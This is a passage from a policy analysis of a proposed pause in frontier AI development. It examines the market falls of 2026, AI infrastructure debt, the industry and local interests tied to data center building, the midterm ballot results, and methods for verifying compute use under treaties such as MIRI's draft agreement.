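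Markets fell slightly on Monday. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, slid 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Nvidia closed down 3.3% and its rival AMD 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had each risen 1% to 2% that morning, which fits Luria's view that hyperscalers could benefit from building less. By October 6 the S&P 500 was at a record high, according to Marketplace's *The stock market gap between AI and everything else is growing* (2026).

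The quick recovery is weak evidence that a real pause would be harmless, because few investors had reason to expect one. Luria pointed out that no developer had announced a moratorium on training. President Trump called the threats to safety from AI "a hoax" that same Monday and played down the need for regulation. Chuck Carlson, who runs an investment firm, told Reuters that the problem would come if companies started canceling orders and construction deals, and that he wanted to see something more concrete than talk. The fall was also caused by oil climbing above $108 a barrel and by investors expecting the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week.

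Some investors thought safety rules might even help. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth argued that a credible safety framework would make long-term spending on data centers easier to finance. He has a point, since lenders to a 20-year project have reason to prefer predictable rules to a sudden ban after an accident. But he meant rules that would let the buildout continue, and he worried about "regulatory overreaction," which many investors would take to include a pause.

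### The $3 trillion fall in November

The second shock was much larger. On November 3, US voters backed many candidates and ballot measures that would restrict data centers. The wider stock market rallied on Wednesday, but shares of companies that depend on new data centers fell. The electricity company Vistra lost 14% that day, and Vertiv, which supplies data center equipment, lost 13% (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). On Thursday the selling spread, and US stocks lost roughly $3 trillion in value.

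Chipmakers had one of their worst days since March 2020, with AMD and Micron down about 14%. Microsoft fell only about 3%. CoreWeave lost 18% over two days, according to *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026). Shares of suppliers and indebted neoclouds again fell much more than those of the companies that pay for the buildout.

The obvious explanation is fear of regulation. Oreskovic quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who responded to the vote by moving his forecast for the peak in spending growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027. Ives estimated that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States would be canceled. He still expected large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, so he was predicting slower growth rather than a halt.

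In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) blame doubts about revenue instead. AI stocks had already fallen sharply in October. The research firm Gartner estimated on October 14 that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue over the same period. CoreWeave's shares fell 17% around that time. Then in late October, still several days before the vote, large technology companies lost about $400 billion in stock value, going by the headline of Cranny (2026), *AI dreams meet reality as Big Tech faces $400bn stock wipeout*.

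Gartner's $3.4 trillion gap isn't a forecast of investors' losses. A data center that opens in 2029 would earn most of its revenue after 2030, so the comparison includes its cost but leaves out much of its income. However, profit will be lower than the $3.6 trillion in revenue, because some of that money will go on power and staff, and chips bought in 2026 may be nearly worn out by 2030.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Doubts that were already weeks old don't explain why Vistra and Vertiv fell so far the day after the vote. But the vote would have mattered less if investors had been confident that data centers would pay for themselves, because a company that can barely cover its debts can't afford a delay. Some technology companies also reported weak earnings on Thursday. The Bank of England links recent market swings both to uncertainty about the pace of data center construction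 and to doubts about future AI earnings.

The fall in share prices was the first step toward a credit crisis, but the later steps didn't follow. Three weeks afterward, the Bank reported that spillovers between markets had been limited and that the UK financial system had been resilient. Share prices can fall a long way without borrowers missing payments, and CoreWeave's shares had partly recovered by mid-November. A real pause would be a harder test, because it would reduce the income that borrowers use to pay their debts.

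### Is the pause to blame if the debt was already bad?

If Gartner is roughly right, many of these loans could go bad even without a pause. A pause would then mostly make losses happen sooner rather than create new ones, and it would be responsible only for the additional damage. That damage could still be serious, because a sudden shock gives borrowers less time to raise money than a gradual disappointment does.

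Stopping sooner would also limit how much companies borrow. Hyperscalers are adding more than $300 billion of AI bonds in 2026, so a supply halt a year earlier would have left lenders with much less at risk. MacCarthy and Klaus cite the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who thinks the backlash against data centers might save AI companies "from themselves." In their example, companies plan 1,000 data centers when the industry can support only 100, and political opposition prevents some of the 900 excess ones. This argument supports halting construction, but it gives little support to a research halt that lets building continue, because companies would keep borrowing after their models stopped improving.

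Whether borrowers can repay existing loans depends heavily on customers continuing to pay for existing models. MacCarthy and Klaus think current models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. They report that Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. If customers mostly buy cheaper models, a pause in frontier development shouldn't drive many of them away. But businesses are also moving to open-weight models and limiting their staff's use of AI to save money, which would reduce developers' income with or without a pause. Many leases were also signed in expectation of growth, so steady revenue might not be enough to pay for them.

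Governments could cushion the losses. A central bank could lend to sound institutions that were short of cash. A government could also rent idle chips for safety research, which would keep money flowing to the chips' owners and lenders. In the earlier example, about $7.1 billion a year, a little over half the normal rent, would cover the payments on a one-gigawatt site. The support would cost less if it went only to borrowers whose failure might cause others to fail.

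However, the Bank of England warns that rising public debt is reducing governments' capacity to respond to shocks, and several governments' borrowing costs are near their highest in two decades. A promise to rescue lenders would also encourage them to take more risk before the pause began. The Bank is lowering the amount of capital that British banks must hold, which could allow £175 billion of extra lending, according to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026). More lending could help borrowers refinance, but banks with less capital are less able to absorb losses.

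### Fear of a crash and its likely cost

A government that announced a pause would probably see share prices fall within hours, and its opponents would blame the pause whatever the other causes. Trump wrote on November 5 that the market had crashed because Democrats "had a big Tuesday." But the benefit of a pause is that a disaster doesn't happen, and this wouldn't show up in a stock index.

The headline losses overstate the cost. November's one-day fall of $3 trillion was about five times the estimated value of the computing that would be lost in a year-long full shutdown, and at least 20 times what would be lost if the leading developers left their research chips idle for a year. Part of the $3 trillion was also a transfer rather than a loss to society.

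A credit crisis would be a real loss, though, so even a small chance of one matters. US output fell by about 4% in the 2008–09 recession. If a pause had a 10% chance of causing a fall that large for two years, the expected cost would be about $270 billion, more than the cost of idling the research chips. At a 1% chance, it would be $27 billion. Nobody has published a good estimate of this probability, which surely differs a great deal between a research halt and a full shutdown.

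Fear of a crash therefore seems exaggerated if regulators phase in a research halt and let companies keep serving customers. It is much more reasonable if they impose a sudden full shutdown with no plan for the debts. It will also become more reasonable for every kind of pause if AI borrowing keeps growing faster than the revenue available to repay it.

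## Who has a stake in continued building, and does that block a slowdown?

Chipmakers, utilities, landlords, builders and some local governments earn money from new AI data centers and would lose that income if construction stopped. Most of them have much less reason to fight a limit on training, because chips that serve customers would still need buildings and power. The industry has won important decisions on chip exports, but it did badly in the November 2026 elections. No government has imposed a pause on frontier training, so nobody knows how hard these groups would fight one.

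### Why built assets create opponents

A pause would take a lot of money from a few companies, while its benefits would be spread across almost everyone. The economist Mancur Olson examined why people who share an interest often fail to act on it in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Helping takes effort, but each person gets the benefit whether they help or not. According to *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, a group can overcome this if it is small enough or if it has "selective incentives", meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member takes part.

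Nvidia is an extreme example of a small group with a large stake in continued building. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers, and net income of $65.3 billion. If data centers account for the same share of profit, a year without data center sales would cost Nvidia roughly $240 billion in profit at that quarter's rate. Lowering the chance of such a year by one percentage point would be worth about $2.4 billion to the company, whereas no ordinary voter could expect to change the outcome alone.

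Owners of long-lived assets have a further reason to fight policies that threaten those assets. Colgan, Green and Hale (2021), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, describe climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as fossil fuel plants, and owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. They find that obstruction by the first group has been a large barrier to effective policy. Green, in *Existential Politics*, adds that oil companies and electric utilities stand to lose trillions of dollars in the energy transition, while the owners of green assets are fewer and politically weaker.

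The comparison with fossil fuels is useful, but data centers differ in two ways. A power plant can run for 40 years, whereas most of the money in a data center is spent on chips that last only a few years, so most of the owner's investment will soon wear out even without a slowdown. A data center can also switch from training models to serving customers, while a coal plant can't stop emitting carbon without shutting down or adding expensive equipment.

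People who live near data centers resemble the coastal homeowner, because they face higher electricity bills, noise and pressure on the water supply. But a data center causes these problems whatever its chips are computing. The people who would benefit from a pause in training have no particular asset at risk, which makes them harder to organize.

### What each group earns and what it has done

**Chipmakers** have the most to lose from a supply halt and the longest record of fighting sales limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to sell even Nvidia's weakened H20 chip to China. In July, after Jensen Huang had lobbied President Trump in person, the government said it would grant the licenses. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power, in return for 25% of the revenue.

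CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a campaign of nearly $10.5 million by the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, to protect sales to China. Sources told CBS that he spoke with government officials several times a day. The campaign cost less than half a percent of the $2.4 billion in the example above.

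**Utilities** make money by building. A state commission normally lets a utility recover the cost of a power plant from its customers, plus a return of roughly 10% a year on the money shareholders put in. If shareholders funded half of a $2 billion plant, they would earn about $100 million in the first year. That return is much safer than a data center's income, though it isn't guaranteed. In December 2025, Georgia's commission approved nearly 10 gigawatts of new capacity for Georgia Power, mostly to serve data centers.

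If those data centers never opened, the commission would have to decide whether shareholders or other customers paid for the unused plants. That risk gives households a reason to oppose building the plants. By the December vote, Georgia's voters had elected two Democrats to the five-member commission, but neither had taken office. In November 2026 they elected a third, giving Democrats control for the first time since 1996, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

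**Landlords** provide buildings, power and cooling, and large tenants usually install their own chips. The rent doesn't depend on whether tenants use those chips to train models or to serve customers. A halt in chip supply would hurt landlords with unfinished or empty buildings, since tenants would have no chips to put in them.

**Builders and construction unions** earn their money before a data center opens, and a finished one needs few workers. Building trades unions have often supported projects at local hearings. They have a direct interest in new construction, including the jobs counted earlier, but little interest in what finished data centers compute.

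**Local governments** may depend on taxes from data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, expected nearly $900 million from them in fiscal 2025, a little under 40% of its general fund. Much of this comes from a tax on the computers inside, whose taxable value falls every year as they age. To maintain this revenue, the county needs owners to keep installing new chips. A halt to chip supplies would reduce its income within a few years, while a research halt that let owners keep upgrading would reduce it much less.

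Taxes can also turn people against data centers. Texas exempts them from sales tax, and the research group Good Jobs First puts the projected cost at nearly $3.3 billion, Ruddock reports. Rural Texans in counties without data centers share that cost but get none of the property tax revenue. Senator-elect James Talarico campaigned on ending the exemption.

### Paid either way

The table compares a research halt that lets construction continue with a supply halt.

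| Group | Research halt | Supply halt |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | May sell fewer chips | Lose almost all AI sales |
| Utilities | Keep selling power to existing sites | Lose the return on plants they haven't built |
| Landlords | Keep collecting rent from solvent tenants | Lose new leases; may charge more for finished sites |
| Builders and unions | Keep working if orders continue | Lose most data center work |
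| Local governments | Keep most of the tax | Lose tax as chips age |
| AI developers | Can't improve their models | Can't expand, but can do research with existing chips |

A research halt would most directly affect AI developers and their investors. The other groups could probably tolerate a short halt. A longer one would give them more reason to object, because customers may want less new capacity once models stop improving, and some tenants may stop paying rent. A utility planning a power plant for 2030 may also oppose a limit on training today if it expects a limit on construction to follow.

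This makes a supply halt harder to pass than a restriction on training. A government that wants to avoid a fight with the whole supply chain has a reason to restrict training and let construction continue, even though that lets an overhang build up.

### Owners who would gain from a halt

Some owners of existing data centers should welcome a halt to new ones, because scarcity would let them charge more. Suppose the stock of chips would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in a year, and customers would spend the same total on computing regardless of supply. After a year without a halt, the chips running today would earn 40% of that spending. If a halt allowed only the chips already on their way, and the stock grew by a quarter, today's chips would earn 80%.

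The data center owners with the most to gain from a slowdown have finished sites, short leases and no large orders for new equipment. A cloud company whose customers have locked in their prices would have to wait for the contracts to end before raising them. Hyperscalers have interests on both sides because they own most of the existing chips but have also promised enormous sums for new ones. Developers that rent computing capacity, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would pay more for any extra capacity.

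MacCarthy and Klaus argue that even the developers could benefit if data centers were scarcer. They describe the race to train better models as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company spends heavily because it fears falling behind, though all would be better off spending less. Scarcity would make the next model more expensive and less likely to win customers from a rival. Companies could then use more of their chips to serve customers, which brings in the revenue.

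This is plausible for companies that already sell a lot, but much less so for a developer whose investors are paying for a future breakthrough. Scarcity could also intensify the race, since a company that bought up the remaining capacity would deprive its rivals of it. The companies that might gain from a halt haven't campaigned openly for one. A cloud company would find it awkward to ask for a ban on new data centers while telling investors how fast it plans to grow.

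### AI money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry spent much of its election money through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate. These groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan capital expenditure in 2026 that averages slightly more than that every hour.

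The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state AI laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million himself.

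Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. The industry's spending may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and the RAISE Act still takes effect in January 2027.

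After that, the super PACs became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, by Sledge's count. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

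Supporting safe candidates can still earn goodwill. These groups are modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. She thinks much of Fairshake's leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of its money, so visible losses weaken it. The AI groups also tailored their ads to the candidate's party. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one ad praising a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior."

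None of this directly tested a pause, because neither network made one the issue. The industry could also afford to spend far more if it thought a halt was likely. But in these elections, money couldn't protect candidates once voters connected them with data centers.

### Do these groups form a coalition?

They share an interest in growth, but so far they have mostly lobbied for different things. Leading the Future's best-known donors are investors and software executives, and the national rules they want would not give a utility permission to build a power plant. Public First's backers want rules that Leading the Future opposes. Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, came closest to a common effort. It spent heavily in Ohio, and Ruddock counts it among the pro-data-center groups.

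Chipmakers and their customers have taken opposite sides on legislation. In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it, while Microsoft, one of its largest customers, supported it. A cloud company short of chips has good reason to want fewer sent abroad.

Most of these groups would probably oppose a national ban on construction, because nearly all of them would lose from it. They might disagree about a limit on training, since developers are divided on it and many of their suppliers have little at stake.

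### What voters did

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). (Ruddock counts 13 states.) Forty of the measures went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

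More than half of the data center measures were in Ohio, which already has over 200 data centers. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities that banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned them outright. Voters elsewhere chose milder rules. One Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million, and several of the seven Illinois measures were only advisory.

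Olson's argument can explain both these results and the industry's usual advantages. In a small town, a data center's burdens fall on a fairly small group of neighbors, who can see what they stand to lose and can organize easily. A group called Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote.

Opposition also reached governors' races. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after calling for a moratorium on new data centers, and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine want pauses too. The position had support in both parties. Krueger notes that Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, adopted the call for a moratorium and won reelection. But some of these governors will need their legislatures to agree before their campaign promises can become law.

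Opponents could block a large share of construction. MacCarthy and Klaus cite one estimate that 41% of planned US capacity is in states backing a pause, and another that stricter local scrutiny could threaten half of proposed additions. The United States has received 72% of the world's new chips since 2022. If it would otherwise have kept that share, and opponents blocked half of its additions without any moving elsewhere, worldwide additions would fall by 36%. A stock of chips that would have grown 2.5-fold in a year would still nearly double.

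The voters' reasons were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution. A voter with those concerns might be satisfied if the company built its data center in another state.

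Krueger instead thinks the elections show that voters want a pause on AI itself. He cites polls in which most Americans support one, and says most would even support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. Krueger campaigns for a moratorium, and people can support a pause in a poll without having to give anything up, but the movements against data centers and for an AI pause do seem to be getting closer. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that already fights data centers, published Schlosberg and Jones's appeal, *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (2026). Groups like this could give the campaign for a training pause the local organization it lacks.

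### Why AI companies might want to slow down

A stake in building does not always make companies oppose a slowdown. When Amodei called for slower development in September, Altman and Elon Musk, who also head leading AI developers, both responded favorably.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the skeptical explanation that slowing down suits whoever is ahead. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and that all of its proposals would benefit the company. Anthropic wants the government to require testing and auditing that the company already does, which would cost its rivals more. Amodei also wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals if they get in its way.

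Self-interest is harder to apply to all three men. If a slowdown merely locked in Anthropic's lead, Altman and Musk should have rejected it. But they may have seen a chance to catch up, since limiting the leader gives its rivals more time. They may also have expected to save money. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

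A company can profit from a policy that is also good for everyone else, so finding a selfish motive doesn't settle whether to slow down. But motives do affect which rules to trust. The leading company might prefer a limit that keeps every company in its current position, while a company in second place might prefer one that binds only the leader. The three companies also gave up little by making the statements, because none of them stopped training.

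### What the industry has actually won

The clearest victories are on chip exports. Besides the decisions to allow H20 and H200 sales, Nvidia benefited when Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill in December 2025. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) also reports that documents show the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. Trump had his own reasons for these decisions, including the 25% cut, so lobbying may not fully explain them. But the outcomes were close to what Nvidia wanted, even though national security officials and many lawmakers had wanted something else.

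That influence has limits, since the administration still restricted Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad in November 2026. In July, lawmakers had added the AI Overwatch Act to the next defense bill. As first proposed, it would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions.

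Then a scandal weakened Nvidia's position. Huang reportedly had a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, though he disputes that description of the person. Lawmakers and advocates said the reports made Congress more likely to act, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). On December 3, Congress was still considering the limits on chip sales, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), which said Trump might have to bargain.

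Forethought argues that if Nvidia could get export controls on its chips removed, the pressure against destroying most of the physical economy to enforce an AI treaty would be orders of magnitude greater. The comparison is fair for that policy, and probably for a long supply halt, which would cost chipmakers far more than losing one foreign market. It is less convincing for a research halt, since companies could keep buying chips to serve customers.

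The industry seems to do best when a few officials decide and most voters aren't paying attention. Trump could change export policy after talking with Huang, and Georgia's commissioners could approve 10 gigawatts of power capacity even though voters had just replaced two of them, but nobody could make a similar deal with the voters of 41 communities. A training limit would be more like an export rule than a zoning vote because the White House or Congress would have to write it. It would also contain many technical details that lobbyists could try to influence, such as the size of an inference floor.

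## Do large data centers make a pause easier to verify?

Large data centers make it fairly easy to find most of the world's AI chips, but not to tell what the chips are doing. Verification matters because a government is unlikely to accept a pause if it suspects that a rival is ignoring it. A full shutdown would be the simplest kind of pause to check, since an idle data center that has been switched off uses almost no power. A research halt that let companies keep using their chips to serve customers would be much harder to check, and the tools to do it weren't ready in late 2026.

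### Why size helps

A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 165,000 H100e for 100 days, by the earlier estimate. That many chips cost billions of dollars, come from very few manufacturers and draw well over 100 megawatts. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that inspectors can measure compute and that only a few companies have much of it. Electricity use alone would be a less reliable guide, because electricity has many other uses.

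### How outsiders find data centers

Epoch AI tracks data centers mostly from public evidence. In one example from its *Methodology*, researchers had read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings there that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana.

AI data centers can look like warehouses or factories from above, but they have a distinctive combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units also indicate how much power the chips can draw, because they have to remove the heat the chips produce. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. They then convert cooling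 capacity into power for the chips, and power into computing capacity, measured in H100e. The method can produce large errors. The researchers first estimated Microsoft's Wisconsin site at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

When Epoch AI launched the project, the 13 sites it covered held about 15% of the world's AI compute. By December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that the project covered 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret. The researchers concentrate on large sites in the United States that opened in 2024 or later, and they say that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute.

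A site just under 100 megawatts could still matter in a pause. At that size, a site could support roughly 90,000 to 120,000 H100 equivalents, based on the ratios of chips to power for OpenAI's supply and for Colossus 2. That is enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in five or six months. Governments would have much better information than Epoch AI, including company records, power data and their own satellites. But a government trying to hide a data center would also take more care than Amazon does.

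### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the research institute RAND, gives the most detailed account of the problem. Under its scheme, the owners and users of large numbers of chips declare what they have and what they use it for. Inspectors then verify that the declared uses are genuine and allowed, and that there are no undeclared uses large enough to involve thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

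The two tasks break down into four questions:

- Did the chips really do the work their owner declared?
- Was that work within the rules?
- Did chips in known data centers also do something their owner didn't declare?
- Does anyone have a hidden data center, or a large collection of chips scattered across many places?

Only the last question is about finding chips. To answer the others, inspectors need to know what happens inside buildings they have already found. A sensible violator would choose whichever kind of cheating inspectors were least likely to notice. If inspectors had a 95% chance of finding a hidden data center but only a 40% chance of noticing misuse of a declared one, the violator would misuse a declared one.

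### Seeing what the chips are doing

Training and inference use the same chips, so inspectors can't tell them apart by looking at the hardware. Baker and colleagues think power readings may help distinguish the two, but only roughly. Even an accurate measure of the split might not be enough to verify a pause. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the shares of compute used for training and inference reveal little about whether a company is secretly developing AI. Inference can also produce training data.

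A more precise method is for the owner to keep records of the models, inputs and outputs, and for inspectors to rerun a random sample on chips they trust. If 5% of the records were false and every false one failed the test, rerunning 60 records would give inspectors about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 0.5% were false, they would need to rerun about 600 for the same chance.

An owner could also leave work out of the records. Inspectors would need a separate estimate of how much computing the site had done, perhaps from power meters, to compare with the declared total. The meters and the calculations would have margins of error, and a violator could hide some work within those margins.

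Inspectors could also tap the network cables and check whether the data passing between chips matches what the declared work should produce. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data center's external connections would cost less than 0.01% of the site's total cost. Taps inside the site would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, and would probably have to sample the traffic because there is too much to record in full.

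These checks could expose trade secrets because the records would include a company's models and code. Baker and colleagues suggest testing the records on a small set of computers that the company and the inspectors both guard. The inspectors would supply and run the machines, and the company would control what information left the room, which could be little more than a pass or fail result.

In principle, AI chips could keep a secure log of their work, which would give the most complete information. But security features built into chips have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's, despite its high security certification. Engineers usually can't repair such flaws after manufacture, so governments might have to replace millions of chips.

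Staff are the simplest source of information. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each person independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, a group of 287 would have a 76% chance of producing at least one report that year, compared with 14% for a group of 30. A government would choose loyal people for a secret project, so the real chances could be lower. Baker and colleagues also warn that violators will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

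| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Needs little or no new technology | Nobody knows how reliable it would be |
| Rerunning work and metering power | Can work with existing chips | A violator could hide work in the margin of error |
| Network taps | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features in AI chips | Gives the fullest view | Hackers could probably defeat current versions |

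### What was ready in 2026

Only the methods in the first row of the table were close to ready. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a field that is still developing basic components and pilot systems. The field is also small. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people came to a workshop on preparing for international agreements. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, also by Cankaya, describes a full monitoring system that could be added to existing data centers, but it is a working draft that invites experts to point out its mistakes.

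Some of the components have commercial uses, which should speed up their development. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype that would prove which model produced a given output. The prototype would help Anthropic detect tampering with its models, and inspectors could use the same technique to check declared inference.

In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten, whose author has recommended grants to groups working on the technology, estimated that getting it ready would take one to two years. A research halt that began before it was ready would have to rely on interviews, informants and inspectors stationed in the data centers. If rivals didn't trust those methods, their fallback would be a full shutdown.

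### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, published the draft treaty mentioned earlier. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

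These limits are so low that Grok 4's training run was about 500 times as large as the largest one allowed. By the training-run formula given earlier, about 330 H100e could reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and a group of chips that small wouldn't stand out in a satellite image. Being able to see giant data centers therefore does little to help enforce the limit directly.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes concentrating chips in monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place elsewhere. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they would need almost six years to perform 10^24 FLOP, though only three weeks to perform 10^22. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, power data, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from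 the factory.

At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. They would also check that approved training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research. MIRI's researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that research, few enough for interviews and intelligence work to be useful. The researchers believe the scheme would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but expect it to become less effective as AI advances.

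### Plan A's estimates

Plan A would allow far more computing than MIRI's draft, so it depends more on monitoring activity inside data centers. Plan A estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare to each other. It also estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion in total, and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new site.

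For the $44 billion site described earlier, monitoring would cost $44 million to $440 million. By the earlier figures, shutting the site for a year would cost about $6.2 billion more than idling only its research chips. If monitoring allowed governments to choose a research halt instead of a shutdown, the savings would cover even the higher monitoring cost in less than a month. Cost is therefore a weak objection to monitoring. Building the system in time and getting rivals to trust it would be much harder than paying for it.

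Estimates of how much compute would escape monitoring vary. One member of the Plan A team has a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute. Astral Codex Ten describes governments finding 98.5% of existing chips and a cheating country hiding 1.5% of its own. With 20 million H100e in the world and a tenth of them in China, 0.5% of the world's total is 100,000 H100e, while 1.5% of China's is only 30,000.

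### The same fraction hides more each year

A hidden project with 0.5% of the world's chips becomes more powerful as the total grows. The table assumes the project uses all its chips for one 100-day run at the speed and utilization assumed earlier. To limit hidden chips to 75,000 H100e, inspectors would have to account for the share of the world's compute shown in the last column.

| World stock | Hidden chips at 0.5% | FLOP in 100 days | Share inspectors must account for |
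|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million H100e | 75,000 | 2×10^26 | 99.5% |
| 40 million H100e | 200,000 | 6×10^26 | 99.8% |
| 100 million H100e | 500,000 | 1.5×10^27 | 99.9% |

In the first row, the hidden run is a little under half the size of Grok 4's. In the last row, which Dean forecasts the world will reach at the end of 2027, it is three times as large. 75,000 H100e could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 11 hours.

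However, a hidden project's position also depends on what other developers are doing. In Plan A, legal developers keep advancing with far more compute than the hidden project. One version of the scenario has about 500,000 hidden H100e at the start of 2029, out of 200 million in the world, and roughly half of the world total is used for research. The legal research effort is 200 times as large as the hidden one, so the hidden project would have great difficulty overtaking it.

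In a pause, legal developers stop advancing, so a hidden project can catch up. At the rate of software progress given earlier, a project with 1/200 of the compute would need about five years to reach the level where the others stopped. This assumes that the pause doesn't slow that progress and that the project can use all the improvements. Plan A expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, partly because the deal would slow algorithmic progress. Even so, one of its designers estimates about a 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the legal ones or come close enough to force them to act.

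The number of hidden chips doesn't have to grow with the world's stock. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, a hidden project that began with 75,000 H100e could not add more, and its chips would gradually wear out. When the world's stock reached 100 million H100e, the project would have less than 0.1% of it. The longer governments wait to start tracking chips, the more chips could already be missing. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly argues that research and policy changes made now could make later agreements cheaper to verify and reduce the security concerns they raise.

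### Can anyone trust the starting count?

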